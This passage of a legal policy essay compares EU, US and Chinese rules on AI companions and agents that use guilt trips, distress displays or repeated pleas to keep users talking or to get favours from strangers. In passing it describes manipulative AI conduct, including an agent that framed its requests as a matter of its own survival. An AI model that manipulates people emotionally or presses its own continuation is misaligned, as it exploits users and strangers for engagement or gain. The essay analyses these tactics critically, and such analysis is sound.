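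The duty protects anyone who interacts with the system, not just its customers. Someone who gets a phone call from an unfamiliar agent has the same right to know it is an AI as the person who sent it. Loan sales fell sharply when a chatbot identified itself, so this rule may do more than any other existing rule to reduce pressure from AI callers.

The disclosure rule still leaves much uncovered. It binds the company that provides the AI system, not the business that uses it to make calls. It doesn't require an agent to say who it is acting for, so "I'm an AI assistant" is enough even when the person has no idea who wants the favour. It also does little for users of companion apps, who already know they are talking to software.

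### European consumer law

The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers how businesses treat consumers, with or without AI. It bans aggressive practices, meaning harassment, coercion or undue influence that significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice and is likely to make them take a "transactional decision", such as buying something, that they would not otherwise have taken.

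The directive also blacklists some practices as always unfair, so a regulator doesn't need to show that they affected anyone. One item forbids a trader from telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk if they don't buy. This is the closest thing in European law to a ban on guilt trips, though lawmakers wrote it long before software could make such appeals. Yun, the iLands agent that called looking for work "a survival mechanic", came close to breaking it. But Yun is not a trader, and a court would have to decide whether an agent's computing budget counts as the livelihood of the person or company behind it. Another item bans persistent and unwanted solicitation by phone, email or similar means.

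A plea to stay in a conversation doesn't ask anyone to buy anything, but that would matter less under the proposed Digital Fairness Act. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal makes explicit that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. An app that used undue influence to stop people from logging off could then be breaking consumer law without taking any money.

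The Commission's proposal, published on 11 November 2026, is not yet law. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to take positions. The act would replace the 2005 directive, keep most of its substance and apply 12 months after entering into force. It would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The EU's Digital Services Act already contains a similar ban, but that ban covers only online platforms and leaves out practices that the 2005 directive covers. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for infringements that affect much of the EU.

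Two parts of the proposal are relevant to goodbyes. The first is a blacklist of ten deceptive designs. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that it includes repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. If saying goodbye counts as a decision, an AI companion that kept pleading after a second or third goodbye could break this rule, though a single plea probably wouldn't.

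The second is Article 17, on features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, including certain interactions with AI. A Chinese report on a leaked draft, Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), describes the AI features as systems that simulate personal relationships to prolong use. For the most part, companies would only have to let users switch such features off. The Commission considered requiring them to be off by default but rejected this, partly because it would disrupt companies' business models. Domínguez de Olazábal worries that companies will use the off switch to defend manipulation. The switch also seems badly suited to attached users, who may not want to turn off a companion's affection even when its pleas keep them up at night.

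The proposal defines vulnerability more broadly than the AI Act does. It would include misfortunes or circumstances "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome its recognition that circumstances can make a person vulnerable. Bereavement might qualify under this wording, but ordinary loneliness might not be grave enough. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that loneliness, exhaustion or money trouble can change how someone responds to commercial pressure, and that companies can detect these states and adapt to them.

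Another proposal, the EU KIDS Act of 17 September 2026, may give children stronger protection. It would require companies to avoid features that simulate relationships with minors in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, gives the example of a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them and promises always to be there. Each message looks harmless by itself, but together they may lead the child to rely on the companion. Roeingh places a bot that acts upset when the child leaves in the grey area between ordinary use and dependency, and thinks companies will struggle to predict when a design crosses into dependency.

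### The United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act's ban on manipulation, so the relevant law comes largely from the states. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law does not forbid a chatbot from pleading with someone who wants to leave.

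New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, is similar. It requires a procedure for suicidal users, as well as a notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The repeated notices might help someone who has lost track of time.

Washington State goes further with House Bill 2225, passed in 2026 and effective in January 2027. It requires operators of companion chatbots to take reasonable measures against manipulative ways of prolonging a relationship with a minor. Its examples include simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to end a conversation, spend less time on the app or delete their account. These examples match the emotional neglect tactic almost exactly, but the "one more thing" hook may fall outside them because it expresses no distress.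 This part of the law does not protect adults.

California's 2018 bot-disclosure law bans using a bot online to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote. It protects people even if they never signed up for anything. A bot doesn't break this law if it discloses what it is, or if it hides its identity only to ask for a favour, since a favour is neither a purchase nor a vote.

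Federal law is strictest about phone calls. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 generally forbids calling mobile phones with an artificial or prerecorded voice without the person's prior consent, except in emergencies. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. People who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. The law isn't limited to sales calls, so it can cover an agent asking for a favour. Courts are less certain to apply the ruling than they were in 2024, because the Supreme Court decided in 2025 that federal trial courts don't have to follow the commission's reading of the statute.

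The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices of any kind. An AI companion that falsely claimed to be human to keep a paying customer would clearly be deceptive. The FTC could act against a sad plea that deceives no one only if the plea were unfair, meaning that it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. People can usually avoid a plea by closing the app.

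The FTC has acted against designs that cost customers money by making it hard to leave a service. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the agency's claims that it had signed people up for Prime without proper consent and made cancelling difficult. That month, for a study rather than a prosecution, the agency also ordered seven companies to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and how they profit from keeping users engaged. State attorneys general have focused on children too. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026, accusing it of endangering children. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* notes that a bill in Congress would go much further and ban AI companions for minors.

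### China

Five Chinese government agencies issued final rules on humanlike AI services on 10 April 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*). The rules took effect on 15 July (Chen, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*, 2026). Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists users' emotional dependence among the risks that led to them.

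In December 2025, China's internet regulator published a draft that addressed goodbyes more directly than any of the European or American laws that cover adults. It required services offering emotional companionship to give users an easy way to leave and barred them from obstructing users who tried. When a user asked to leave by pressing a button or typing a keyword, the service had to stop promptly. The draft also banned using "emotional traps" to lead users into unreasonable decisions. Chinese agencies often revise drafts before issuing them, so these clauses are evidence of what the regulator wanted but don't establish what companies must now do.

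A rule in that form would cover both the curiosity hook and the guilt trip, because it depends on what the user asked for, not the emotion in the reply. It would not cover agents that write to strangers. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* explains that the draft applied mainly to services offered to the public in mainland China and excluded both companies' internal tools and products for users abroad.

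### How the laws compare

| Law | Who is protected | Conduct covered | Harm to be shown | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Anyone | Manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behaviour | Significant harm, actual or likely | National market surveillance authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Anyone who interacts directly with an AI | Failing to tell people it is an AI | None | National market surveillance authorities |
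| EU unfair practices directive | Consumers | Misleading, aggressive and blacklisted practices | Likely effect on a decision; none for the blacklist | National authorities and courts |
| EU Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Consumers | Also manipulative interfaces and addictive features | Likely effect on a decision; none for the blacklist | National authorities and the Commission |
| California SB 243 | Users of companion chatbots | Missing disclosures and suicide procedures | Injury to the person suing | Injured people |
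| California bot law | People in California | Hidden bots used to sell or to win votes | None, but intent to deceive | Mainly the attorney general |
| New York companion law | Users of AI companions | Missing notices and suicide procedures | None | Attorney general |
| Washington HB 2225, engagement rules | Minors who use companion chatbots | Guilt and other pressure to prolong a relationship | None in the rule itself | Attorney general and injured people |
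| US law on artificial voices | People who receive calls | Calls without consent | None | Federal regulator, states and people called |
| US FTC Act | Consumers | Unfair or deceptive practices | Substantial injury, if the practice is unfair | FTC |
| China's draft on humanlike AI | Users in mainland China | Obstructing users who want to leave; emotional traps | None for obstructing an exit | Internet regulator and other agencies |

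### Small favours and strangers

Most of these laws would not cover the mass requests in the earlier example, which cost 100,000 people 45 cents each, or $45,000 in total. The AI Act lets regulators consider how many people a practice affects, but the European Commission also requires the effect on each individual to be material and significant. A loss of 45 cents won't meet that standard however many people suffer it.

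American law, at least as written, is more flexible on this point. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, a small harm to a large number of people can be a substantial injury, but emotional effects will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. Most of the $45,000 harm is emotional. About $40,000 of it is the discomfort of the 40,000 people who refused, at $1 each. The other $5,000 is the net loss to the 10,000 reluctant helpers, for whom the burden of the favour outweighed its benefit. A regulator who counted only that loss would miss about eight-ninths of the harm.

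Companion laws protect users, so they don't cover strangers who receive an agent's email. These recipients have no account with the company behind the agent, and often can't find out which company that is. Consumer law helps them only if the sender is a business dealing with them as a consumer. It wouldn't help the colleague whom Priya's agent asked to cover a shift, or a researcher whom an agent asked for advice. The EU generally requires businesses to get consent before sending marketing emails to individuals, and the United States requires senders to let people opt out, but a request for an unpaid favour usually isn't marketing.

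The AI Act protects strangers, but the duties it places on businesses using AI don't apply to someone who uses an AI system for purely personal purposes. A hobbyist whose agent pestered thousands of people would therefore probably not be breaking the Act, although the company that built the agent would still have its own duties.

### Should the law go further?

One reason to close the gap is that nobody will hire a lawyer over 45 cents or one more minute in an app, so the harm continues unless a regulator can act for everyone at once. The European Commission already counts the value of people's time in its estimate, reported by Domínguez de Olazábal, that the Digital Fairness Act would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year. A law would also help companies that let people leave, since they would no longer lose attention to competitors that don't.

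Lawyers who favour new rules also point out that the existing ones work slowly. Much deceptive design was arguably already illegal, but Domínguez de Olazábal argues that it spread anyway because regulators had to prove unfairness through complex assessments. A blacklist of banned practices avoids the need for those assessments. DSA Observatory's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) proposes widening the legal definition of commercial practices to cover all the influences and designs that consumers encounter online.

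The main danger, as that proposal shows, is a law that covers far too much. Its definition is broad enough to include the ticket machine's "please". Regulators would have to separate courtesy from manipulation case by case, and philosophers have not settled that distinction even in theory. Human fundraisers and salespeople use the same pressure every day, so lawmakers would need to justify banning it only for machines. The better justifications are that agents can operate at scale and don't get embarrassed, but these support limits on how often agents ask rather than on how politely they ask.

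The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and other technology companies told the European Commission that existing EU law already addresses these harms. This is partly true of sales and subscriptions, but much less true of favours and unwanted conversation. The think tank finds the argument superficially appealing and accepts that several reasonable laws can interact badly. In the United States, a ban on emotional appeals would also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects much commercial speech, though rules against lying would be easier to defend.

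The evidence is another reason for caution. The known effect of guilt-laden goodbyes is small, and hardly anyone has measured how often agents get favours from strangers. Badly designed rules can also cause a backlash. European websites made cookie consent tedious, and the annoyance became an argument against privacy law. Chatbots that interrupted every conversation with warnings could produce the same reaction.

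Lawmakers could avoid most of these problems with a narrow law that requires agents to accept a first refusal or goodbye, with the same exceptions as the design rule for emergencies and user-set reminders. A regulator could enforce it without deciding whether the agent was manipulative or the harm was significant. European law already bans persistent unwanted solicitation by traders, and this law would extend that principle from sales to requests of any kind, and from consumers to anyone an agent contacts. It would not limit first requests to strangers. Limiting those would require a consent rule like the American one for artificial voices, and even that law has not stopped robocalls, partly because many of the callers are hard to trace.
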